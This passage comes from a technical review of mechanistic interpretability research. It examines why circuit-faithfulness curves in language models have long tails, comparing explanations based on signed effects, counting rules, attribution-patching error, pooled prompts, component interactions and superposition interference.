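Changing the distribution would not fix the fit. If the effects are positive, additive and correctly ranked, no edge can add more than the one before it, so the faithfulness curve can never get steeper. Given the values at 4,000 and 16,000 edges, faithfulness at 8,000 would then have to be at least 0.92. Elimadi measured 0.91, and rounding can't explain the difference, so at least one of those assumptions must be false for these edges.

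### Effects with signs

When the ranking uses absolute scores, the formulas above describe absolute mass, which may have little to do with faithfulness.

Suppose a tail contains 10,000 edges, each of which raises or lowers the logit difference by 0.01 percent of its full value. Ignoring sign, their effects add up to the full logit difference. If the signs are random, the net effect is typically only about 1 percent, because it grows with the square root of the number of edges. If 55 percent of the edges raise the logit difference, the net effect is 10 percent, as large as the gap that remains on Elimadi's curve at 4,000 edges. A slight imbalance among thousands of effects that nearly cancel could therefore account for all of the missing faithfulness.

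Mixed signs can also reduce the number of extra components needed for the last few percent. Oskin ranks contributions by signed value and counts how many are needed to reach a given share of the net total. In the five models where he checked this, reaching 99 percent took only 1.16 to 1.25 times as many components as reaching 90 percent. The supporting contributions add up to many times the net total, so the running sum passes both targets early, while it is still rising steeply and before any opposing contributions are added.

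### Effects that interact

The effect of removing several components together can differ from the sum of their individual effects. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of their summed contributions, because of self-repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-writing and backup heads together, the effect was nearly twice the sum of the heads' separate effects. The effects of a random set of the same size were approximately additive, so the discrepancy comes from how these particular heads interact.

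Interactions affect how many edges a circuit needs because a component's value depends on which others the circuit already contains. Suppose part of a behavior runs through many separate paths of three edges each, and a path contributes only when all three are present. If the ranking within the tail is no better than chance, keeping half the edges leaves one path in eight complete. Recovering 90 percent of these paths' combined effect takes 97 percent of their edges. The gain per edge also rises as edges are added, which a sum of separate positive effects cannot produce. In Elimadi's curve, the gain per edge rises after 8,000 edges, though opposing effects that enter earlier could also cause this.

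### Responses that saturate

The gradient scores behind most rankings assume that the output changes linearly with each activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares these scores with exact patching for the attention heads in IOI. One head has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765, but plain attribution patching estimates 0.17 and ranks it 27th. Correcting for curvature raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The paper finds that attribution patching tends to underestimate the effects of heads whose activations change a lot between the clean and corrupted prompts.

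A circuit built by adding heads in the estimated order will include 26 others before this one. Misranked components therefore lengthen the measured tail even when the true effects are concentrated. EAP-IG should reduce this error but not eliminate it.

The choice of output measure can have the opposite effect. If a model choosing between two names has a logit difference of 4.0 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, a circuit that produces a difference of 3.0 has a faithfulness of 75 percent in logits. The probability of the correct name is 0.98 in the full model, 0.95 in the circuit and 0.50 on the corrupted prompt, so the circuit's faithfulness in probability is 94 percent, and the unexplained share of the behavior appears to be 6 percent rather than 25.

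### Lists that end

The power-law formula for s above 1 assumes an endless list, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the missing share has to reach zero at the last one. With s = 1.5 and an endless list, going from 4,000 to 16,000 edges halves the missing share. If the list stops at 32,491, the same step divides the missing share by more than 4, because the circuit then contains about half of all the edges. Elimadi's measured drop from 0.10 to 0.02 is a factor of 5, so much of the apparent speed-up in the last stretch could come from the limited number of edges.

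A finite list also allows slower declines, with s at 1 or less, because the effects have a finite sum. Over an endless list, they would add up to infinity. For s below 1, Newman's formula for the share of wealth held by the richest part of a population can be translated to ranks: the top fraction p of a long list holds about p^(1−s) of the total. At s = 0.5, reaching 90 percent of the total takes 81 percent of the components, and reaching 95 percent takes 90 percent. At s = 1, a direct sum over 32,491 edges shows that reaching 90 percent takes 33 percent of the edges, and reaching 95 percent takes 58 percent. When effects fall this slowly, the number of components needed depends on the length of the list, so splitting the same model into more and smaller components raises it.

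## The view that the tail comes from the counting rule

The number of components a behavior seems to need depends on the total their contributions must reach. Oskin argues that the choice of total produces most of the tail. In his account, a few dozen components determine a prediction, and thousands of others are counted only because the usual rule treats contributions toward the answer and away from it the same.

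### Three totals for the same prediction

Oskin trained a baseline model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and studied its predictions on ordinary text. He counts 46,080 components, one for each MLP neuron and each attention channel. Component u adds to the logit of token t the amount

κ(u) = a(u) · ⟨c(u), γ ⊙ (U(t) − Ū)⟩ / ρ

Here a(u) is the component's activation, and c(u) is the fixed vector it writes to the stream. U(t) is the token's output direction and Ū is the average of these directions over the vocabulary, so the score is relative to a typical token. The gain γ and the size ρ of the final vector reproduce the model's last rescaling step, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The contributions add up exactly to N, the net amount that all the neurons and channels supply, excluding what the initial token and position vectors supply directly.

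The number of components needed to account for 90 percent of a prediction depends on whether the 90 percent is of the net, positive or absolute mass. Components are added in order of signed contribution for net and positive mass, and in order of absolute size for absolute mass. Across 115 predictions of the model's top token, each with a probability of at least 0.3, the median count is 53 for net mass, 11,974 for positive mass and 23,971 for absolute mass.

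The counts differ so much because the contributions nearly cancel. In this model the opposing mass is about twenty times the net. If the net is 1, the positive contributions add up to 21, the negative ones to −20, and the absolute mass is 41. Across the eighteen models Oskin measured, the median ratio of opposing mass to net is seven. Other groups trained twelve of those models, and the gap between the counts appears in all twelve.

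| Model | Components for 90% of net mass | for 90% of absolute mass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's baseline | 53 | 23,971 | 452 |
| GPT-2 small | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 752 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |

The net count also has almost no tail. Raising the target from 90 to 99 percent adds at most a quarter more components, and lowering it to 80 percent removes only about a fifth to a quarter. Oskin concludes that the tail is enormous in absolute terms but that its effects sum to almost nothing.

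Work on an image classifier supports part of this argument. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) splits each neuron's contribution into edges, then more finely into whole paths. The finer split leaves the net contribution unchanged but roughly triples the ratio of gross to net. A count based on gross mass therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the network.

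### Removing components, or keeping only a few

A short list could still be an artifact of how components are counted, so Oskin tested it by intervention. He removed the k top-ranked components at the position where the model makes its prediction. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing k random components changed at most 5 percent at any k he tried. For each prediction, he also looked for the smallest k at which removing the top k components changes the predicted token. The median was 13, excluding the 27 percent of predictions for which no such k exists.

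Removing components by signed ranking also changes the other logits less, relative to the target. When he removed the top 16 components in that ranking, the target logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in the other logits. The ratio was 2.9 for the top 16 by absolute contribution, partly because that ranking includes components that strongly lower the target logit, and removing them can raise it.

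A second test looks for a small set of components that can produce the token on its own. The search starts with the components whose removal changed the answer and sets the output of every other component at that position to zero. The kept components then recompute their outputs from the remaining inputs. If the model does not produce the token, the search finds the kept component whose contribution has fallen furthest below its usual level and restores the components that feed it. Once the model produces the token again, the search removes every component that the set does not need to produce it.

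Oskin excluded the 12 percent of 150 predictions that needed no components because the token vector alone led to the same answer. The search succeeded on 115 of the others, with a median of 8 components. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so on 7 percent of predictions. In the twelve outside models, the medians range from 2 to 16, although the search often fails in some of them. In Qwen2.5 7B, it succeeded on 32 of 60 predictions.

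Writing zeros almost everywhere puts a model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, so Oskin repeated the test with a more natural background. For each layer, he fitted a linear map that predicts the stream after the layer from the stream before it, and used the map's output in place of the zeros. A simpler search than the one above found sets with a median size of 18 components, compared with 16 with zeros. The small sets therefore don't depend on using zeros.

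The random control is weaker than it looks because only the search uses the answer to choose components. There are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose eight components from 46,080, so some sets might produce a given token for reasons unrelated to the intact model. A search for sets that produce some other token would be a closer control. However, when Oskin kept the same set in a context with a different answer, it produced the original token only 7 percent of the time, so the sets do not simply produce the same token regardless of context.

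The model also contains several small sets of components that can each produce the same answer. A search that began from random components succeeded nearly as often as the original one, and in a fifth of the cases where both succeeded, the two sets they found had no components in common. A component outside one small set may therefore belong to another.

### The remainder as upkeep

If 53 components account for the prediction, the other 46,000 must have some other function. Oskin considers whether they prepare information for later tokens, promote rival answers, or maintain the residual stream.

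To test the first, he removed everything at a position except the circuit, or except an equally large random set. The two removals raised the cross-entropy (the average prediction error) on the next 16 tokens by similar amounts, 0.090 and 0.071, and the ratio stayed near 1 out to 512 tokens. This shows the circuit is no more useful to later tokens than a random set. The test is weaker evidence about the remainder, because both removals delete nearly all of it and both do some harm.

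Rival answers get a good deal of support. In six models, the second-place token received 63 to 84 percent as much net push as the winner. But by the net count, only a few dozen to a couple of hundred components support each rival, which leaves most of the remainder unexplained.

That leaves upkeep, which Oskin calls carriage. It consists of moving information from layer to layer and keeping the stream organized so that many concepts can share it. This work would continue whatever token comes next, and its effects on any one logit would be spread over thousands of components and largely cancel. His main evidence is that the fitted linear map accounts for 74 percent of what a layer adds to the stream on held-out positions, while a pure rotation accounts for 63 percent. When he replaced a single layer's output with the map's estimate, the model's answer stayed the same on a median of 92 percent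 of predictions.

The 74 percent is the square root of a share of squared length, so the direction that the map predicts captures 55 percent (0.74²) of the update's squared length. On the same square-root scale, the part that the map misses is 67 percent.

A fixed linear step could also be part of how the model computes an answer, rather than upkeep. The maps alone, with no component's own output added, give the model's token on a quarter of predictions. Oskin observes that the prediction lies within the space the map acts on, so nobody can split the stream cleanly into a part for upkeep and a part for content. The measurement also concerns whole layers, so it doesn't show that the components with small contributions are the ones doing the upkeep. Oskin offers the idea that each component does a little predicting and a lot of carrying only as a plausible reading.

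### Why the signed count is so short

When the opposing mass is twenty times the net effect N, the positive mass is 21N, so 90 percent of N is about 4.3 percent of the positive mass. Raising the target to 99 percent of N raises that share only to 4.7 percent. Adding all the components from most positive to most negative would raise the total to 21N and then lower it to N. The 53 components reach 0.9N during the rise, whereas the intact model reaches N after the opposing components have canceled nearly all of the positive mass.

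Even a list with no leading components would look concentrated under this rule. If 46,080 random numbers come from a bell curve centered just far enough above zero that the opposing mass is again twenty times the net, the largest 285 or so reach 90 percent of the net, and reaching 99 percent takes only 11 percent more numbers. Reaching 90 percent of the absolute mass would take about 30,000, so the rule alone shrinks the count about a hundredfold. The baseline's count of 53 is about a fifth of what such noise would give, which suggests some real concentration, but the removal tests are much better evidence for it than the count.

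A small net total can also make the count unstable. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces credit backward through a model by dividing it among the terms of a signed sum. When those terms nearly cancel, the shares can grow without limit, so the method sets a minimum size for the denominator. Oskin replies that the instability comes from repeating the division across layers, while his count uses a single sum. But the problem occurs without repetition in one of his five successfully trained baselines. Four attention channels in that model write almost the same large vector at every position, and in a test on paired contexts the net count dropped to one or two components. When every component's constant part was removed, the count returned to 94.

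In an appendix, he answers the broader objection that the opposing mass might itself be a mechanism. He collected pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. At each position, he measured how strongly the model pushes down the token it predicts at the other position. If the model had circuits for rejecting a particular answer, it should push that token down unusually strongly.

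The tail does not come from the counting rule. In the baseline, the negative mass on the losing token is 0.96 times its positive mass. The ratio is 0.97 for another plausible candidate and 1.02 for a random word. Covering 90 percent of the negative mass takes 26 percent of all components, and shuffling the signs of the contributions gives the same figure. Removing the eight components with the largest negative contributions to the losing token raises its logit by only 0.3. About three quarters of the mass on each side is a constant that the components write at every position, and subtracting it does not change the conclusions.

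This is good evidence against dedicated "not this token" circuits in ordinary text, but weaker evidence that the opposing contributions can be ignored, because the test removes only eight of many thousands of components. Opposing components can matter as a group. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* removed 24 "brakes", which push against the answer, all at once and compared the result with removing random sets of the same size. As a group, the brakes had an effect opposite in sign to that of the "readers", which support the answer. The net count can't distinguish many weak paths from strong paths that cancel, since the image-classifier study found that both can produce the same small net effect.

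### Producing the token is easier than matching its logit

The search accepts a set of components as soon as the right token's logit exceeds every other token's by any amount. Suppose the right token leads by 4.0 in the intact model and by 0.1 with a small set. The search accepts that set, although with a corrupted baseline of 0, its faithfulness is only 2.5 percent. Eight components can therefore be enough to put the right token first even if reaching 95 percent faithfulness takes thousands.

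Oskin's own measurements show how large the difference can be. In one test, he kept only the 57 components that carry 90 percent of the net and zeroed the rest of the position. The token's lead over its strongest rival fell by 10.84. Keeping a random set of the same size lowered the lead by 36.18, but even a drop of 10.84 changes the answer unless the token was originally more than about 51,000 times as probable as its rival. In a related test, keeping only the circuit preserved 33 percent of predictions when everything else was replaced with zeros, 5 percent with average values, and 3 percent with values from another input.

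He replies that the 90 percent set was never meant to work alone. Zeroing everything else cuts off the inputs that make its members fire, so he built a search that restores the components that supply those inputs. He also concedes that zeroing makes the result look better than it should, because it removes the effects that oppose the target and can leave the target logit higher than in the intact model. His claim that the circuit is necessary is better supported, since removing it changes 74 to 81 percent of predictions, whichever of the three replacements he uses.

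Removing the leading components lowers the target logit by only about half the sum of their contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair and treats removal as a separate measurement, not as a check on the sum. Rescaling may explain some of the shortfall, because it inflates the logits when the final vector is smaller. But to the extent that self-repair is the cause, the remaining components change what they write when the leading ones are removed. That fits poorly with the idea that the remaining components only carry out the same upkeep whatever the model is about to predict.

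### Components that act through others

The signed count credits only direct effects, so it could miss most of the importance of components such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. The sufficiency search can restore a component that provides input to another, but Oskin acknowledges that a component with no direct contribution may never enter a set, no matter how much the prediction depends on it. Counting only direct effects also favors late layers. In the baseline, the later half of the model receives about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from the later half changes 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the earlier half.

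To recover the missing components, he traces each neuron in the circuit back to the sources of 90 percent of its input, then does the same for those sources until nothing new appears. For the median baseline prediction, this expands the circuit from 53 components to a graph of 736, or 1.6 percent of the model. In the twelve outside models, the share is between 1.1 and 3.4 percent and does not rise with model size. Removing the whole graph changes 98 percent of the baseline's predictions, while removing random sets of the same size changes 9 percent.

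So the number of components involved indirectly is much larger than the headline figure, though still a small fraction of the model. This result depends on the same counting rule at every step. About a dozen sources account for 90 percent of a neuron's input by net mass, but it takes many thousands by absolute mass. The tracing also stops at attention channels instead of following them to earlier positions in the text.

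Direct attribution can also err in the other direction. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, found that circuits chosen by direct attribution were consistently larger than those chosen by patching. It also calls the cutoff for such circuits arbitrary. Chen and colleagues found components in the first layer of GPT-2 small that receive high credit on IOI prompts and nearly as much on matched prompts without the task, and they compare these components to a constant bias. By contrast, components of the known circuit in the third to seventh layers appear among the traced contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched prompts.

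Oskin finds that circuits shrink as the model's confidence in its answer rises. He measured every main count on predictions with a probability of at least 0.3, which he states as a limitation of the results. The tail could be longer on harder or less certain predictions, even under his counting rule.

### Faithfulness already divides by a net total

The choice of denominator matters most for tails measured as shares of absolute attribution, such as Elimadi's result that 343 SAE features account for 90 percent of the total. It cannot by itself explain the long faithfulness curves, because faithfulness already has a net quantity as its denominator and is measured by running the circuit rather than adding up scores.

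The ranking can still lengthen those curves. A signed ranking might reach 95 percent sooner and then overshoot, as in the earlier five-component example. Mueller and colleagues separate two aims for a circuit, performing well and matching the model. Whether the first crossing of 95 percent is enough depends on which aim the circuit is meant to serve.

Comparing two prompts also removes part of what Oskin calls upkeep, because any contribution that is the same in both runs cancels. This includes the constants that make up most of the mass in his baseline. Upkeep that depends on the current state remains, because a fixed map carries forward any difference the two prompts have created.

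Contrasts of this kind can still involve dozens of components. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, 14 heads carry half of the direct change in Qwen's preference between two answers, and 46 carry 80 percent. In SmolLM3 the figures are 8 and 45.

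## The view that the tail is measurement error

Oskin computes contributions exactly and asks how to add them up. Most other measurements of the tail use scores that researchers estimate from a limited set of prompts, with gradients in place of real interventions. On the measurement-error view, many small scores are errors in those estimates, and better measurement would give a shorter list of components.

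A faithfulness curve comes from running the circuit, so it can't be entirely noise the way a list of attribution scores can be. Scoring errors can lengthen the curve only by ranking important edges too low.

A few misplaced edges are enough to produce a long tail. Suppose that fifty important edges account for the last 10 percent of faithfulness and that faulty scores scatter them at random between ranks 4,000 and 32,491. Faithfulness then rises in a nearly straight line, to about 0.91 at 8,000 edges and 0.94 at 16,000. Elimadi measured 0.91 and 0.98 for IOI. With a poor ranking, a mechanism that has few real contributors could therefore look much like one spread over half the model, so the case for this view depends on how poor the rankings are.

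### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one IOI prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. For plain EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts removes most of this variation. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 7 percent of the mean. That average becomes hard to tell from zero only when the standard deviation is about seven times the mean. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the typical small score, but it can still reorder edges of similar size. If effects fall with rank k as k^(−1.5), the edges ranked 4,000 and 4,180 differ by only 7 percent, so a cutoff near there is partly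 arbitrary.

Méloux and colleagues also tested whole circuits. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement from the original prompts) and reran the circuit search on each, for three tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 for the bootstrap samples, 0.79 for fresh prompts from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrases.

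These figures are weak evidence about the tail, because some of the circuits were tiny. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct they had between 3 and 33 edges, and the IOI circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82 percent of prompts. Replacing two edges in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.56. So the instability affects the leading edges too. Méloux and colleagues point out that their index treats all edges as equally important, and that a weighted one might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery.

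### Approximating the effect of a patch

More prompts don't help when every estimate is wrong in the same direction. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two situations in which attribution patching can badly underestimate a component's effect. One is saturated attention, where a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token and so barely responds to small changes in its query or key. EAP-IG also addresses this flat-gradient problem.

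The other source of error is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5 percent, the estimate is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true effect. To reduce these errors, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time. They also propose a check that suits the study of tails, in which they set aside the top-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest. The results give a statistical bound on how large any missed effect could be.

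*When Attribution Patching Lies* traces most of the error to the response of the whole downstream network. This network-level curvature is 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself and almost uncorrelated with it. The paper therefore adds a second-order term to the estimate:

effect ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The size of the second term relative to the first shows which estimates to distrust. For head L4H11, which ranks 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution, this ratio is 1.32, above the paper's warning level of 0.3.

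For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average error on the five most important heads is 18 percent of the range of true effects. A single correction lowers it to 12 percent, and splitting the correction into five steps lowers it to 3 percent. But for IOI in Pythia-410M, the single correction overshoots and raises the error from 22 to 47 percent.

Plain attribution patching finds 19 of the 20 most important heads in that test, missing only L4H11. It ranks L4H11 just outside the top group, so the head would join a circuit somewhat late. Small effects also don't vanish when they are measured exactly. Méloux and colleagues found that exact edge effects were generally larger than the EAP estimates.

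Edge rankings can have more serious errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, an older and slower method that patches edges one at a time and discards each one whose removal barely changes the current circuit's output. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. In Pythia-1.4B, ACDC kept 2.8 percent of the edges, about 2,300, and its circuits answered 88 percent of prompts correctly. EAP-IG circuits answered 2 percent correctly at the same size and 60 percent at five times that size.

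A large part of an EAP-IG tail can therefore come from the search method. EAP-IG scores each edge separately and may select edges that don't connect, whereas ACDC tests each edge against the others still in the circuit. But the comparison uses accuracy, which is easier to recover than a logit difference, so it doesn't show how many edges ACDC would need for 95 percent faithfulness.

### Prompts with a weak signal

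*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* offers a more detailed account of when tails grow. It replaces the EAP-IG score with conductance. Where EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by an average gradient, conductance multiplies the gradient at each step between the corrupted and clean inputs by the change during that step:

conductance = Σ (gradient at step k) × (activation at step k+1 − activation at step k)

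Conductance and EAP-IG differ when an activation changes at an uneven rate. Suppose the activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. The true effect is 2/3, which conductance reproduces. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 5/3 × 2/3 ≈ 1.11, so it would rank this edge above one with a true effect of 1.

Conductance scores also sum to the difference between the model's clean and corrupted outputs when they are added over a complete cut through the graph, meaning a set of edges that the whole signal must cross once. Adding the scores of all edges does not give this difference, because the same signal crosses many such cuts on its way to the output.

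The paper drew four separate samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. Conductance circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, but they were not consistently more faithful at a given size. In GPT-2 XL, conductance gave smaller and more faithful circuits on nearly all versions of subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject). Results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive, so a more stable ranking does not reliably shorten the tail.

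The paper also measures unfaithfulness, |1 − F|, on single prompts. For one agreement prompt, a circuit chosen for that prompt alone has an unfaithfulness of 0.267 with 31 edges, but this rises to around 80 with more edges. As with Wu and Barez's marketing question, the signal (the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs) is so weak that dividing by it inflates the unfaithfulness. Across prompts, the raw gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller where the signal is weak, even though unfaithfulness is higher.

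Weak prompts also have heavier tails. To measure this, the paper ranks a prompt's edges by absolute score, divides each score by the total, and computes

μ = Σ (share of edge at rank k) × k

μ is the average rank, weighted by score. For the five-component example at the start, μ is 1.86, and it would be 3 if all five scores were equal. As the model's output difference shrinks, μ tends to rise. A circuit of fixed size then holds a smaller share of the total score and is less faithful.

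The proposed mechanism is selective contribution scaling. When the signal gets stronger, the leading edges contribute much more, while the tail edges hardly change. An invented case with ten leading edges and 1,000 tail edges shows the consequences:

| | Strong prompt | Weak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Leading edges, total | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Tail edges, absolute total | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tail edges, net | 0.1 | 0.1 |
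| Model's output difference | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Tail index μ | 132 | 394 |
| Unfaithfulness of the ten leading edges | 3% | 25% |

The leading edges miss the same 0.1 in both cases, but on the weak prompt this is a quarter of the behavior.

The evidence is mainly rank correlations, which generally hold across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since the scores across a cut sum to the output difference and a small difference often means that the leading edges scored low. The more informative finding is that the tail edges do not shrink with them.

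Sampling error can't produce the constant floor of small scores here, although the floor resembles noise, because each list comes from a single pair of prompts and a rerun would give the same numbers. The floor does affect averages over prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* recommends summing the circuit's output differences over all prompts and dividing by the model's sum, as Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues do. If the ratio is instead computed for each prompt and then averaged, prompts where the model's output difference is small dominate the average and can make a circuit look much worse.

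### Pooling prompts that use different circuits

Averaging edge scores over prompts makes most sense if the same edges matter on all of them. The paper scored 1,000 agreement prompts individually in GPT-2 small and found two groups of circuits, corresponding to different sentence templates, with almost no edges in common. The circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, the circuit from "The teachers the parent" had 754, and their Jaccard index was 0.13. When the first circuit ran on the second prompt, the preference for the right verb form changed from +0.12 to −0.22, so the circuit favored the wrong form.

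Pooling such prompts can turn several short lists of important edges into one long list. If ten templates each rely on their own 200 equally important edges, the averaged ranking contains 2,000 edges, each with a tenth of the effect it has on its own template. A circuit that recovers 90 percent of the average behavior then needs 1,800 edges, even though each prompt relies on only 200.

Pooling is unlikely to explain the whole tail. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the paper also searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, and average unfaithfulness was still above 0.2 with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the graph. A few weak prompts could be inflating that average, but mixing templates does not contribute to it, because each circuit is for a single prompt.

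Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the sentence pattern fixed and varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, running each model three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed set. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same band had a Jaccard index of 0.39, barely above the 0.37 for circuits from different bands. Only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three runs.

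If the unstable edges were noise, adding them to a circuit should have no effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of edges common to all five word sets and added the edges found for only one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on the word set the edges came from and by 0.73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.01. Yet in all but the smallest model, the edges found for at least three of the five sets already closed 99 percent of the gap between the core and the full circuit. The one-off edges therefore seem to substitute for one another in circuits that are largely interchangeable, so an edge's absence from some circuits is weak evidence that it does nothing.

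How long the tail looks in this experiment depends on whether the test keeps individual edges or whole components. The core of Pythia-1.4B has an accuracy of 0.12 with only its own edges. If the test also keeps every other outgoing edge of the components where those edges start, accuracy rises to about 0.97. The core then seems nearly complete only because the test now includes many edges that the search had rejected. Studies that count components can therefore report a short list while still relying on the tail of edges.

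### Components whose effects depend on one another

Even an exact patch on a single prompt doesn't isolate what one component contributes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of patching measure different quantities. Writing a clean value into the corrupted run gives the component's own effect. Writing a corrupted value into the clean run gives

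own effect + interaction

where the interaction is the extra effect that depends on the rest of the model also being in its clean state. It is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and its upper limit grows with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations.

The name-mover head L9H9 has the largest own effect on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.58. Other heads can perform much of the same function in the clean run, so its interaction is −2.28 and its measured effect there is only 0.29, which ranks 12th. The nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads have almost no effect alone, but all rank in the top 26 when the rest of the model is clean. A head can thus be a leading component in one test and part of the tail in the other. Across all 144 heads, the two tests' rankings have a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swaps the names, and 0.51 when it contains three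 unrelated names.

The combined effect of the tail also depends on whether the other heads are intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already patched. A faithfulness test keeps the circuit intact, so it attributes 39 percent of the behavior (1.44 of 3.68) to the outside heads. If the circuit is patched first, their contribution is negative. More prompts would make both estimates more precise, but the two would still disagree.

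Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to build these interactions into the ranking. While patching some heads, they hold others further downstream at their clean values so that these can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, this step raises the score of the primary name movers from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowers that of the backups from 0.74 to 0.60, so the primary heads rank above the backups. Their search method, JuntaLearner, scores whole sets of heads and learns which sets matter. On measures that give extra weight to small circuits, it did better on average than EAP-IG and other attribution methods in models of up to 8 billion parameters. So some components seem to be in the tail only because researchers scored them one at a time. The main experiments rank attention heads, so they don't show how much the method would shorten a tail of thousands of edges.

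### Whether more data shortens the tail

Measurement error is a good explanation for why two searches return different circuits and why rankings lack a natural cutoff. If it also explained the length of the tail, better data should shorten the tail. Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts would halve them. If the tail consisted of such errors, its absolute mass would also halve, and the misplaced edges would move up the ranking.

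The most direct test of this view would be to count how many edges are needed to reach a fixed level of faithfulness as the number of prompts grows, but none of the studies discussed here reports this. Repeated searches give some indirect evidence. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that at least two of their three runs had selected, accuracy improved by about 5 percentage points. Some of the error therefore does average out, but this result doesn't measure the length of the tail.

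Some scoring rules would produce a tail even with unlimited data. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. Under this rule, a component with an average effect of zero gets a positive score. If its estimates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the score stays near 0.8σ no matter how many prompts the researcher adds. Averaging before taking the absolute value would bring the score toward zero.

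## The view that the tail is interference between features that share space

Exact patching on a single prompt involves no sampling error, yet it still finds many small effects. On the interference view, these effects are noise in the model itself. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions can't fully separate them, so each feature slightly disturbs the others. With more prompts and better estimates, researchers could measure this noise more accurately, but they wouldn't reduce it.

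### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely active, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A space of 256 dimensions has room for only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further directions must overlap with others.

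Overlap matters when a later layer reads a feature. In a survey of the subject, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the result of a linear readout of feature i as

readout(i) = ⟨v(i), w(i)⟩ f(i) + Σ ⟨v(i), w(j)⟩ f(j), summed over all j ≠ i

Here f(j) is the strength of feature j, w(j) is its direction, and v(i) is the direction used to read feature i. The first term is the signal and the sum is cross-talk from other features.

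Three features can have directions that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, reading all three gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors. But if all three are equally active, they cancel, and no later layer can distinguish this state from one in which nothing is active.

The survey also gives a lower limit on the total overlap among d unit-length directions in m dimensions, which implies that the typical (root-mean-square) overlap of a pair is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For Elimadi's 12,288 SAE features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this minimum is 0.035. If 32 features were active at equal strength and with random signs, cross-talk at that level would make an inactive feature look about a fifth as strong as an active one.

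Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) explains that connections between features overlap too. Suppose the model learns a weight of 1 from feature A to feature B. Another feature that overlaps A by 0.3 then gains a connection to any feature that overlaps B by 0.5, with a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This connection exists even if nothing in the training data supports it. If it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior, it is called an interference weight.

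In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to restore them. Each feature should connect only to itself, so any connection between two different features is interference. They trained the network twice from different random starting points. The real connections were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version of the task, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a small weight isn't necessarily interference.

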